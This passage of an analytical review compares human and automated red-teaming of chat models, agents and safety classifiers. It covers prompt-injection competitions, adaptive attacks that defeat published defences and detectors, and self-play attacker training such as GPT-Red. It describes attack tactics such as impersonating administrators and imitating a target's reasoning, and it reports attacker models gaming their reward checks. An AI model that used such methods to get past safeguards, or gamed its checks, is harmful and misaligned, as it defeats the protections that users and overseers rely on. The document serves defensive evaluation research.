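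347 × 472.5 + 6,280 × 8.0 ≈ 214,200

On that reading, the automated pairs accounted for about three-quarters of all attempts, and the two groups' efficiency looks very different:

| | Automated or mixed | Manual only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 347 | 6,280 |
| Share solved | 69.5% | 47.6% |
| Attempts per pair | 472.5 | 8.0 |
| Attempts per solved challenge | about 680 | about 17 |

One user sent 37,698 attempts, so a few people may account for much of the automated average. Even so, automated attacks did better than manual ones per challenge, though much worse per attempt.

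People were also faster when they succeeded. The median solve took 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, nearly 8 times as long, although the paper's abstract gives a ratio of 5.2. Mulla and colleagues warn that selection affects this comparison, because someone who can solve a challenge in two minutes has no reason to write a script.

Two of the published attacks show how the methods differ. On a challenge with a chatbot in front of a database, a script varied the form and wording of its queries and succeeded on its 614th attempt. On another challenge, a person recast the forbidden request as a guessing game and succeeded on the 12th attempt. A patient person might eventually have reached the database too, but most people would have given up long before 600 attempts.

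### Does self-selection explain the gap?

Crucible's users decided for themselves whether to automate, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't in skill, persistence or the challenges they chose.

Differences in which challenges users attempted explain little of automation's 22-percentage-point lead. If the users who automated had only matched the manual success rate on each challenge they attempted, they would have solved about 48%, using the paper's rounded figures, almost the same as the manual average of 47.6%. Leaving out the two challenges that no purely manual user solved narrows the gap to about 17 points. Automation was ahead on 25 of the 30 challenges, though often based on only a handful of users.

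Differences between users are a more serious problem. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41% of users never solved anything. Many were probably curious visitors who tried a few messages and left, and nearly all of them would count as manual users. Someone who writes a script can program and has already decided to put in some work.

The labelling method strengthens this bias. Mulla and colleagues first labelled sessions with 10 or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. They then trained a classifier on these and other labels, and the number of requests was its most important feature. An attack abandoned early was therefore more likely to be labelled manual. The final labels came partly from two language models, which disagreed widely. One identified 580 automated sessions and the other 881.

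Casual visitors could account for the whole gap. If 31.5% of the manual pairs came from people who quit before seriously trying, and none of the automated pairs did, the remaining manual users succeeded 69.5% of the time, the same as the automated rate. The study doesn't report the share of early quitters, but 31.5% is plausible for a free public website.

Selection also biases the comparison against automation in one way. A user who succeeds by hand stops there and counts as a manual success, while a user who fails by hand and then writes a script counts as automated. The automated group therefore includes some cases that users could not solve by hand, which may be why mixed approaches did worse than scripts alone.

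The Crucible data are good evidence that hundreds of varied attempts will often beat a guarded chatbot, but only weak evidence that a program attacks better than an equally skilled and patient person. Making many attempts would help less against a safety classifier, because repeating a text doesn't change its score.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The most direct comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They argue that developers test defences too gently, with fixed lists of old attacks or generic programs not adjusted to the defence, while real attackers study the defence and change tactics. The researchers therefore adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

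| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that stress the user's own request or forbid harm | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent |
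| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task; 95% with full knowledge of MELON |

Except for the Data Sentinel figure, these are shares of goals, not attempts. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence and checked the successes by hand. The check mattered because one of their reinforcement learning attackers had learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which was not evidence of a weakness in the defence.

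Only the search program attacked the same targets as people did. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro used earlier attempts and their results to write eight new versions of an attack. The program tried each version on the agent, and another model graded how close it came to succeeding on a scale from 1 to 10. The program kept strong candidates of different lengths and kinds, and stopped after at most 800 queries. Newer models are more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a program of the same design would probably do better today.

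The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text that an agent would come across while using its tools. The agent's tasks came from AgentDojo, a public test for agents that use services such as email and chat. Entrants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers didn't tell them which defence, if any, was in place.

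### A crowd against a single run

People and the search program both attacked 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a defence and a model. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 20 of them (69%). Nasr and colleagues conclude that human red teaming remains a valuable complement to automated attacks. Their appendix gives several reasons for caution about the comparison.

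The biggest caveat concerns headcount. The 100% figure treats all the participants as one attacker. Usually fewer than 500 people attempted a given scenario, but a group that size can succeed even if each member is a weak attacker. If 100 people each had a 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The program had only one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. If each further run had a one-in-three chance on every scenario it had missed, five more runs would raise its total to about 96%. More queries within a run would have helped less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

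Comparing the program with individuals removes the crowd's advantage. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on about 75%, which was about two scenarios more than the program. The program beat the other two people. A difference of two scenarios is too small to rank the best person above the program. The individuals also chose how much effort to spend on each scenario, while the program worked through all of them in the same way.

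People as a group needed fewer queries than the program to get their first success, but Nasr and colleagues point out that a program that makes far more attempts could still be quicker or find more failures overall.

The two sides also worked under different rules. Unlike the program, participants could appeal to human judges when the automatic scoring rejected an attack, and they earned more points for shorter attacks, which encouraged them to keep trimming an attack that already worked.

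The prizes for brevity make the competition's success rates per submission almost meaningless. For two of the detectors, the researchers published these rates for six models each, with and without the detector, and in nine of the 12 cases people succeeded more often with it in place. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, their success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard screened the text. A detector can block an attack but has no obvious way of making one more likely to succeed. More likely, different people took part, or successful entrants resubmitted shorter versions of the same attack.

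### Results for detector classifiers

The four detectors provide the closest evidence on safety classifiers. Each is a separate model that reads text and either flags it as an attack or lets it through. Three are small BERT-based classifiers that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The search program received each detector's score and decision as feedback, much as a developer's own attacker would.

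The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo, and the last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
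| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard shows how misleading a fixed test can be. It stopped every copy of the template, yet the program got past it in 71% of scenarios, and half of those successes took no more than 46 queries. (The median leaves out scenarios in which the program never succeeded.)

The detectors that stopped more attacks also tended to make the agent fail more ordinary tasks. Some of PIGuard's strength may come from flagging a lot of input, harmless or not, as a detector with a very low threshold would. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent failed just as many ordinary tasks with Protect AI, which stopped fewer attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep what robustness they have at a false positive rate that users would accept.

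These success rates measure the detector and the agent together. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the program succeeded in 75% of scenarios both with no detector and with PromptGuard, so the agent itself probably resisted the attacks that failed. PIGuard lowered the program's success by 26 to 39 percentage points across all four agents.

There is much less evidence about human attacks on detectors than about automated ones. Nasr and colleagues report 123 successful human attacks in the strictest setting and hundreds in total, and describe these as matching or exceeding the automated results. But the human results are counts of successful texts and the automated results are percentages of scenarios, so the two can't be compared. The counts show that people got past detectors without seeing any scores, but not which attacker did so more often.

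The program's successful texts mostly read like routine office notes, such as a reminder to log a change or notify a colleague. Such notes give a detector little evidence of an attack. The program tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and text that imitated system logs, but the researchers noticed no new tactics.

This kind of failure carries over poorly to a classifier for harmful content, because the text itself contains the harm and a careful reader could in principle find it. The effort an attack takes carries over better. A program with access to a small classifier's scores can often get past it within a few dozen queries, and a developer should assume the same of a small harm classifier until tests show otherwise.

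### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a comparison that fails the first condition. A published study reported success rates of 89% for a method that varies a chat model's settings and 31% for GCG, the gradient search method. The first method was given 392 answers per goal and was counted as successful if the best-looking one was harmful, while GCG was given only one answer per goal. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The competition's figures of 100% and 69% have a similar flaw, because they compare a crowd's results with those of a single run.

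Repetition alone can explain much of the success of attacks on chat models. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B, set to high randomness, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same requests, although with a different judge. When a program succeeds after many tries, the content of its attacks may therefore have contributed little.

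The judge can violate the second condition even when it is the same for everyone. If *α* is the attacker's true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

where *TPR* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *FPR* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a person and a program both truly succeed 30% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of the real successes of each. If it wrongly accepts 5% of the person's failures and 20% of the program's, the person will appear to succeed 30.5% of the time and the program 41%.

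Such a difference is quite likely in practice. Attacks that end in near-gibberish, which people rarely write, can make a chat model ramble, and judges tend to mistake the rambling for harmful answers. When the target is a classifier, the judge reads the attack itself, and it may misread a program's garbled sentences more often than a person's fluent ones.

Applied to people and programs that attack a safety classifier, the two conditions lead to fairly demanding requirements:

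- Both attack the same version at the same threshold, and both see its scores or neither does.
- Both pursue the same goals, and the goals are really harmful. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activity in one test set, only one clearly broke the policy.
- The researchers record queries, working hours and cost, and report success at several budgets. They give results for individuals as well as for the group.
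- Chance decides who uses which method. On Crucible, this would have meant asking a random half of the users to write scripts.
- Judges don't know who wrote a text, and the researchers check the judges' error rates separately for people and programs.

Redwood's study met several of these requirements but had no independent machine attacker.

Even a comparison that met every requirement would show only who finds more failures, not whose failures survive retraining.

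### Do people and machines receive different instructions?

People and programs may also find different failures because they were told to look for different things. Feffer and colleagues reviewed red-teaming instructions and found consistent differences between those for people and those for programs. Instructions for programs usually begin by assigning a role, such as an expert red teamer, and a goal. They often include a statement that ethical limits don't apply, and they specify the output format. Instructions for people tend to begin with the purpose of the exercise. They may suggest topics and strategies, and they frequently list things participants must not do.

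These differences could easily affect the results. If the rules bar people from certain subjects, a program without such rules will seem to find failures that people missed. Suggested topics instead steer people towards failures the organisers already had in mind.

Feffer and colleagues' simulations suggest how much wording might affect success. Their attacker, a language model, succeeded in 21.7% of attempts when its instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. That ratio of about 1.5 is the same as the one between automated and manual success on Crucible. However, only some of the original templates contained examples, so other features of those templates may explain part of the difference.

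The researchers did control which harm the instructions named, and this affected success nearly as much as the choice of target model. Changing the type of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. More precise instructions sometimes made attacks less effective. Against GLM-5.2, the largest open-weight target, physical-harm attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only that broad category and about 5% of the time when they named something more specific.

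These simulations included no people, so they can't show that instructions cause the differences between human and machine attackers. A researcher could test this by giving people and a program the same instructions, because any difference that remained would have to come from something else. The simulations show that this experiment is practical, since all five sets of instructions came from exercises with human participants and the language model could follow them after light editing.

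The Crucible study comes closest to comparing people and machines on the same target, because everyone attempted the same published challenges. In the competition, people had a cash incentive to write short attacks, while the program worked from a long prompt with a role, tips and rules. The incentive and the prompt alone may explain some of the differences between their attacks.

### What each comparison leaves open

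| Comparison | Target | Unit counted | Result | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Defended chat models | Goals | People above 70%, programs in single digits | People had several turns and programs had one; all the people were experienced |
| J2, 2025 | Chat models | Goals | Model attackers about level with experienced people | Stronger attacking models than in 2024; the failures may differ |
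| Mulla and colleagues, 2025 | Chatbots that guard a secret | Pairs of user and challenge | Automated 69.5%, manual 47.6% | Users' skill and persistence; about 59 times as many attempts; uncertain labels |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025, whole crowd | Defended agents | Scenarios that anyone beat | People 100%, program 69% | Many people against one run; appeals for people only; prizes for short attacks |
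| Nasr and colleagues, 2025, individuals | Defended agents | Scenarios | Best person 75%, program 69% | Only three people; uneven effort |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025, detectors | Agents behind a detector | Successful texts for people, scenarios for the program | Both got through | No common unit; only the program saw scores; the agent's own resistance |
| Feffer and colleagues, 2026 | Chat models | Attempts | Wording changed a program's success | No people took part |

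## Does a machine attacker find more when it is trained against its target?

Training helps a machine attacker find more failures, at least in the kind of target it trained against. OpenAI's GPT-Red was better at attacking agents than GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI built it from, when both could test their attacks on the target. In one test, the gap was larger on the harder tasks. The closest experiment on a guard classifier produced a better classifier but didn't measure how much the attacker's training contributed.

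In self-play, developers train an attacker model and a defender model at the same time, each against the other's latest version. People write new attacks slowly, while a trained attacker can keep producing them for as long as somebody pays for the computing. A fixed attacker also becomes less useful as the classifier improves. If it uses ten tricks and the classifier has learned to recognise nine, most of its attacks no longer improve the classifier. An attacker that is still learning stops getting rewarded for those nine, so training pushes it towards the tenth or towards something new. Self-play still requires some way to decide which attacks worked.

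### A generator trained against a guard classifier

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained two models together in rounds: a guard classifier called DuoGuard and a generator that learned to write text DuoGuard would misclassify. The main version of DuoGuard has 0.5 billion parameters. The generator was an "uncensored" language model with 8 billion parameters, which would write harmful text on request. The starting data was about 2.06 million labelled texts from public datasets, 81% of them in English and the rest in French, Spanish and German.

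1. The generator reads a labelled text, called the seed, and writes eight new texts in a chosen language. One prompt asks for harmful texts and another for harmless ones, so that each new text should keep its seed's label.
2. A filter removes refusals, texts much longer or shorter than the seed, and texts that seem to have lost their label. For this last check, the original, untrained generator rates each text from 1 (safe) to 5 (extremely unsafe). A text from a harmful seed needs at least a 3, and one from a harmless seed at most a 2.
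3. The classifier labels the remaining texts. The researchers add only its mistakes to the training data, then train a new classifier from scratch.
4. The researchers train the generator on pairs of its own texts, so that it learns to prefer those that fooled the classifier.

Redwood's generator failed because it was rewarded for texts that weren't harmful. The filter addresses this problem, since a text that fools the classifier but no longer fits its label can't be the preferred one in a pair. The judge is 16 times the size of the classifier, so it can plausibly recognise some harm that the classifier misses. But the filter discards any harmful text that the judge fails to recognise, and the procedure doesn't include a human check of the labels. The prompt also specifies texts that are "nuanced, subtle, and open to interpretation", which encourages borderline cases that human labellers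 disagree about.

Deng and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the generator tries to raise a quantity and the classifier tries to lower it:

average of −log *p*(correct label | text) − *β* × (generator's distance from its starting behaviour)

The first term is the negative log-likelihood, so the generator's reward is highest when the classifier is confidently wrong. The researchers prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and that training converges to it if *β* is large enough. A large *β* keeps the generator close to its starting behaviour. In their experiments, the researchers set *β* to 0.01, which is far too small to satisfy the proof's condition. The proof also assumes that the generated texts keep their labels, so it offers little assurance about the real classifier.

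DuoGuard's average F1 score across six test sets was 74.9 in English and between 71.9 and 73.9 in the other three languages. Llama Guard 3 8B, the best rival classifier and 16 times as large, averaged 63.4 in English. DuoGuard's averages look strong, but the scores for individual test sets are less even.

| English test set | DuoGuard 0.5B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Training portion in DuoGuard's seed data |
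|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 | No |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 | No |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 | Yes |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 | Yes |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 | No |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 | No |

Two of DuoGuard's three big wins came on test sets whose training portions were among its seed data. Without those two test sets and RTP-LX, Llama Guard would lead 69.3 to 67.2. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of seed data as much as the generator.

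A better comparison is between DuoGuard and a version trained on the seed data alone. The first round of generated texts brought large gains in French, Spanish and German, but the generator had not yet been trained, so its training can't have caused them. A simpler explanation is that the classifier finally had enough text in those languages, since only 13% of the first round's generated texts were in English. A trained generator first supplied texts in the second round. Isolating the effect of its training would have required a second classifier that received two rounds of texts from an untrained generator.

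The generated examples also helped classifiers other than the one they had fooled. Classifiers built on two other base models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 75.7 and 76.2 in English after training on the same data, although part of that again comes from the seeds. All these tests used fixed collections of texts. Deng and colleagues didn't have people or a new program attack the finished classifier, and their F1 scores don't show how many false negatives the generator had found.

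### Why a fixed target makes an attacker repeat itself

Chat models provide a clearer test of the attacker's training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. It rewrote a seed request to make it more deceptive, then answered the rewritten request. It could reason privately before writing in either role, and a guard model, WildGuard, judged the result.

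Half of the 26,000 seeds were harmful and half were harmless. The attacker won if it drew out a harmful answer or got the defender to refuse a harmless request. Without the harmless half, the defender could have always won by refusing everything. The attacker also earned a reward for not changing whether a seed was harmful.

The researchers compared this with training an attacker against a defender that never changed, so the attacker could keep using a tactic that worked. By the end, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic from a list of 35, even though it had started from varied seeds, and many were variations on a disinformation campaign. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, and the effective number of tactics, which gives rare ones less weight, was 4.6, compared with 1.9 against the fixed defender. The attacker trained against the fixed defender also kept the seed's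 original intent less often, in only about 60% of its rewrites.

The attacker with a fixed target kept a high success rate, while the self-play attacker's success rate fell as its target improved. The self-play attacker is still more useful for collecting training examples.

Self-play also helped the defender. With a 14-billion-parameter model, attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded on 74.2% of prompts before training. Training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks lowered this to 50.5%, and self-play lowered it to 37.2%. Both methods had an advantage on this test because their seeds came from the same collection. On an older set of public jailbreaks, the two methods' results were nearly identical, at 10.4% and 10.6%. The self-play model answered slightly fewer deceptive-looking harmless requests, 96.9% compared with 98.8% for the defender trained alone.

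Attackers from outside the game still succeeded after self-play. X-Teaming, a program that plans attacks over several turns, succeeded 76% of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model and 66% of the time after self-play, which had used only single-turn attacks. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as judged by the game's own judge. They acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach equilibrium exactly, and the X-Teaming result shows that the trained models were far from it.

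### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes self-play on a much larger scale. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it had recently used for the reinforcement learning stage of a flagship model. All the results below come from OpenAI itself.

GPT-Red mainly attempts prompt injection. Its training rules, known as the threat model, limit it to what a real outsider might control. It can change one tool response, such as a search result or an email, or a few unprotected files, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace, and it can send the target a limited number of trial attacks. Its goals include stealing simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files.

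A training episode has these steps:

1. OpenAI's software picks a task, one defender from a group, a malicious goal and the place where the attack will go.
2. GPT-Red writes draft attacks and tries them on that defender. A tool shows it how the defender behaved, often with the probabilities of the words the defender chose and comments from judge models.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack. The drafts don't count towards its reward.
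4. Programs and language models check whether the attack obeys the rules. If it doesn't, GPT-Red gets a reward of 0.
5. The defender carries on with its task, now with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Both models learn from the result.

The fourth step prevents easy but useless successes. An attacker that could change how a search tool works, not just the text of one web page, would break almost any agent without revealing a weakness that an outsider could use.

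Trial attacks help even an untrained attacker, which succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after seeing each result than when it used the same number of queries on independent tries. GPT-Red learned to use these trials efficiently, while people run them by hand and far more slowly. In one published example, GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five versions of an attack five times each, then submitted one that had worked every time.

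The researchers used a group of defenders to counter mode collapse. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders that resisted different attacks, it had to find each one's weakness. The researchers tested this by training an attacker against nine fixed models and trying each successful attack on the other eight. Many didn't transfer, so the attacker had adapted to its opponents. When the researchers didn't update the defender during training, the attacker became good at beating that defender but did worse against unfamiliar ones and was more likely to repeat itself. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' result.

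Later versions of the attacker were also better at beating nearly every version of the defender, including old ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from a competition with human attackers. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weak Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Both human and machine attackers seem to learn more widely useful attacks when the target is tougher.

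### Where 84% and 13% come from

OpenAI compared how well GPT-Red and people attacked GPT-5.1 on a copy of that competition's scenarios, which differed from GPT-Red's training tasks. OpenAI's company post *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. The two sides had very different opportunities.

| | People in the competition | GPT-5.5, single attack | GPT-Red |
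|---|---|---|---|
| Tries | Unlimited trial runs before submitting | One | Repeated trial runs before one final attack |
| Feedback | The agent's replies, then a verdict on each submission | None | The agent's behaviour and, in training, often word probabilities and judges' comments |
| Incentive | A share of $40,000 in prizes | None | Rewards during training |

The prize money came to about $86 for each of the 464 participants and covered attacks on 13 models. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the two main waves, received fewer attempts than any other model, and ran with its reasoning turned off. People's attacks usually also had to stay hidden, meaning the agent's final answer couldn't reveal that anything had gone wrong. If OpenAI's copy dropped that requirement, GPT-Red had an easier task.

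OpenAI doesn't explain how it counted the human 13%, and the number fits neither of the competition's main measures. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of people's attempts succeeded, depending on the model. At least one person succeeded in 35% of scenarios for Opus 4.5 and in a larger share for the other models. The share of submissions that succeeded, 12.8%, is close to 13%, but it covers all 13 models. OpenAI may instead have tested GPT-5.1 by replaying stored human attacks, many of which people had written against other models.

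If the human figure were the share of scenarios that anyone in the crowd beat, it would be at least 35%. Assuming the same scenarios, GPT-Red's lead would then shrink from 71 percentage points to at most 49, which is still large for a single program against a crowd.

Much of GPT-Red's advantage over people comes from practising on the target. With one attack and no feedback, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human figure, which suggests that the figure reflects single attacks more than what people can achieve with time to revise. GPT-5.5 did considerably better with access to trial runs. GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of trial runs, so the rest of its advantage comes from training.

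In another test, the two models tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios, three times each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. This result is the best evidence in the paper that training helps a machine find difficult failures, although it comes from only ten scenarios that OpenAI designed.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, ordered a new item and offered it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. It did this by posing as a trusted administrator, a trick human con artists have long used.

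GPT-Red's most striking discovery came from an early version, which learned to write text that resembles the target's private reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. OpenAI calls this class of attack novel, but human competitors used it too. It had the highest success rate of the 27 tactics that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3% across all models. GPT-Red's versions worked far more often on GPT-5.1, though OpenAI had selected them from a run that specialised in strong attacks of this kind. The machine's advantage here may lie more in refining the tactic than in discovering it.

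### What training on GPT-Red's attacks did for GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results vary a lot with how unfamiliar the test was.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | What GPT-5.6 had already met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, placed in the user's message | 0.05% succeed | The same attacker |
| Attacks that imitate the target's reasoning | About 4% succeed, compared with 95% on GPT-5.1 | The same attacker |
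| GPT-Red, with trial runs, in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed | The same attacker, but not the scenarios |
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and an entire new domain, coding | The model resists between just over 50% and 89% | Weaker attacks from GPT-Red, in other tasks |
| Stored human attacks from the competition | None succeed, after correcting one grading error | Not these attacks |

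The fourth row is more informative than the first, which is the figure most likely to appear in a headline. The model did much worse on material that OpenAI had kept out of training, although OpenAI warns that scoring errors account for some of the shortfall. Earlier models had also learned from precursors of GPT-Red, so the comparison with GPT-5.1 shows the effect of several rounds of such training. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary abilities and didn't refuse legitimate requests more often.

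The result for human attacks is weaker than it looks because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for other models, and nobody could revise one after GPT-5.6 had resisted it. Nasr and colleagues' work on adaptive attacks gives good reason to expect new attempts would do better. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on stored attacks that people had written in an online game, Tensor Trust, and that test has the same limitation.

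GPT-Red has become a fixed attacker. It broke GPT-5.1 in most scenarios but now rarely succeeds against GPT-5.6, which was trained against it. GPT-5.6 may be robust in general, or it may only resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red uses. Testing it against a new attacker trained to break it, or against people with time to study it, would help show which explanation is right.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, attacks over several turns, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. They also say that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red has not tried. This limit follows from its training, in which OpenAI chose the goals and the places where an attack could be inserted. GPT-Red can find unexpected ways to reach those goals, but its training doesn't reward it for looking for failures that nobody defined.

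### What carries over to a classifier

The biggest obstacle is still the reward, because a program can often check what an agent did but not whether a text is harmful. Even a program's check can be wrong. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the checking program counted the answer as a violation. The researchers describe such tricks as common. An attacker that can exploit a short, explicit rule will probably find many more ways to exploit a judge model's assessments of harm.

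GPT-Red's jailbreak training is closer to what an attacker would need against a safety classifier. In that training, a judge model compared the target's answer with the most harmful answer possible. OpenAI had to add one rule rejecting requests that already contained the forbidden content and asked only for something like a translation, and another rejecting conversations that no real user would plausibly have. Both rules make sense for a chat model, but the first would be wrong for a classifier that screens requests, because a request that already contains harmful material may be one it should catch.

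Other parts of the method transfer more easily. A developer could train a generator against several versions of a classifier at once, so that it would be less likely to rely on one trick. If the classifier were small, this would add little training time. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, each round took about 48 hours to generate texts and 16 to train the generator, but only 10 to train the classifier. Harmless seeds would take the place of the user's original task, so that the classifier couldn't succeed by blocking everything.

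A developer can find out whether training the generator is worthwhile by running the missing control. One classifier would train on texts from a generator that keeps training, and another on an equal number of texts from a frozen copy of that generator. People whose work is in neither training set would then attack both classifiers, and human labellers would decide which of their texts are harmful.

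## Does training on both kinds of attack make a classifier more robust?

Training on both kinds of attack probably helps, but the best evidence comes from question answering, not safety. In that work, adding machine-written questions to human-written ones halved new human attackers' success rate. Safety researchers also mix the two kinds of data, but the main studies don't compare equal amounts of each, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the mixture and how much from having more examples.

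### What a fair test would compare

A fair test starts with one base model and one collection of ordinary labelled texts. The developer trains four copies of the model on that collection, and each copy also gets 4,000 extra examples:

1. more ordinary texts, as a control
2. attacks written by people
3. attacks generated by a program
4. 2,000 attacks from each source

Human labellers check all the extra examples, and the developer sets each copy's threshold so that all four block the same share of harmless texts. People whose work is in none of the training sets then attack all four copies, as does a newly trained program.

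The copy trained on both kinds of attack can be the best choice even if it ranks second against both human and automated attackers. The copy trained on people's attacks may resist human attackers longest but fail quickly against the automated one. A developer who can't choose who will attack should prefer the copy trained on both.

The human half of this test is feasible. Redwood's unaided contractors needed 44 minutes per success against the final classifier. At that rate, 50 successes against each of four copies would take about 150 hours of work. Fifty successes are enough to estimate the average time per success to within roughly 30%, which would detect a doubling but not a small improvement.

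### Types of failure found and types fixed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier has 100 types of failure. A program reaches 60 of them and people reach 30, with 10 types in both groups. Together they reach

60 + 30 − 10 = 80

types. If the two had searched independently, they would have been expected to share 18 types (60% of 30) and to reach 72. An overlap of 10 therefore means that people and the program tend to look in different places.

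Retraining does not always fix a type that somebody has found. Suppose it fixes 90% of the 60 types the program found, because the program supplies hundreds of examples of each, but only half of the 20 types that only people found. Retraining then fixes 54 + 10 = 64 types. The classifier still fails on the other 36 of the 100 types, including 16 that were in its training data.

Retraining can also fix types of failure that nobody found, since different failures may share a cause. For example, training on Redwood's paraphrases gave some protection against people using the rewriting tool. In a count of types, a veiled insult also counts as much as a recipe for a weapon, so the 20 types that only people found could matter more than the program's 50.

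### Adding machine-written questions to people's

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (Bartolo et al., 2021) studies models that read a passage and mark the words that answer a question. Bartolo and colleagues had 87,599 ordinary questions and 30,000 that people had written to fool earlier models. They trained a question generator on the 30,000 and a sample of the ordinary ones.

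The generator used one model to mark likely answers in a passage and another to write a question for each answer. Six question-answering models then tried each question. If at least five gave the intended answer, the researchers kept the pair. Otherwise, if at least two models agreed with each other, their answer replaced the intended one. The researchers threw out the remaining pairs.

Models trained on machine-written questions did worse against human attacks than a model trained on human-written ones. A model trained on 87,598 machine-written questions had an F1 of 44.1 on a stored set of human attacks against BERT, while the model trained on all the human questions scored 65.3. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. Better filtering and a larger set of 380,785 machine-written questions, more than three times the human total, raised the score only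 to 58.7.

The generator also depended on people's attacks. When Bartolo and colleagues trained it only on ordinary questions and had it generate the same number of questions, the result fell from 44.1 to 32.3.

Adding the machine-written questions to the human-written ones worked much better. In the main test, crowdworkers put questions live to one of four models. The software assigned the model at random and didn't tell them which it was. Workers earned $0.20 per question and another $0.50 for each confirmed success, up to 50 questions each. An expert checked every success.

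| Training data | F1 on stored human attacks against RoBERTa | New human questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| Plus 30,000 human attacks | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| Plus 314,811 machine-written questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Plus 1.5 million more machine-written questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Training on human attacks doubled the score on the stored set but barely reduced new attackers' success. The first batch of machine-written questions halved that success, though it added only 5 points to the stored score. The stored attacks came from the same collection as the 30,000 in the training data, so a model could do well on them partly by learning patterns specific to that collection. Vidgen and colleagues had the same problem with hate speech.

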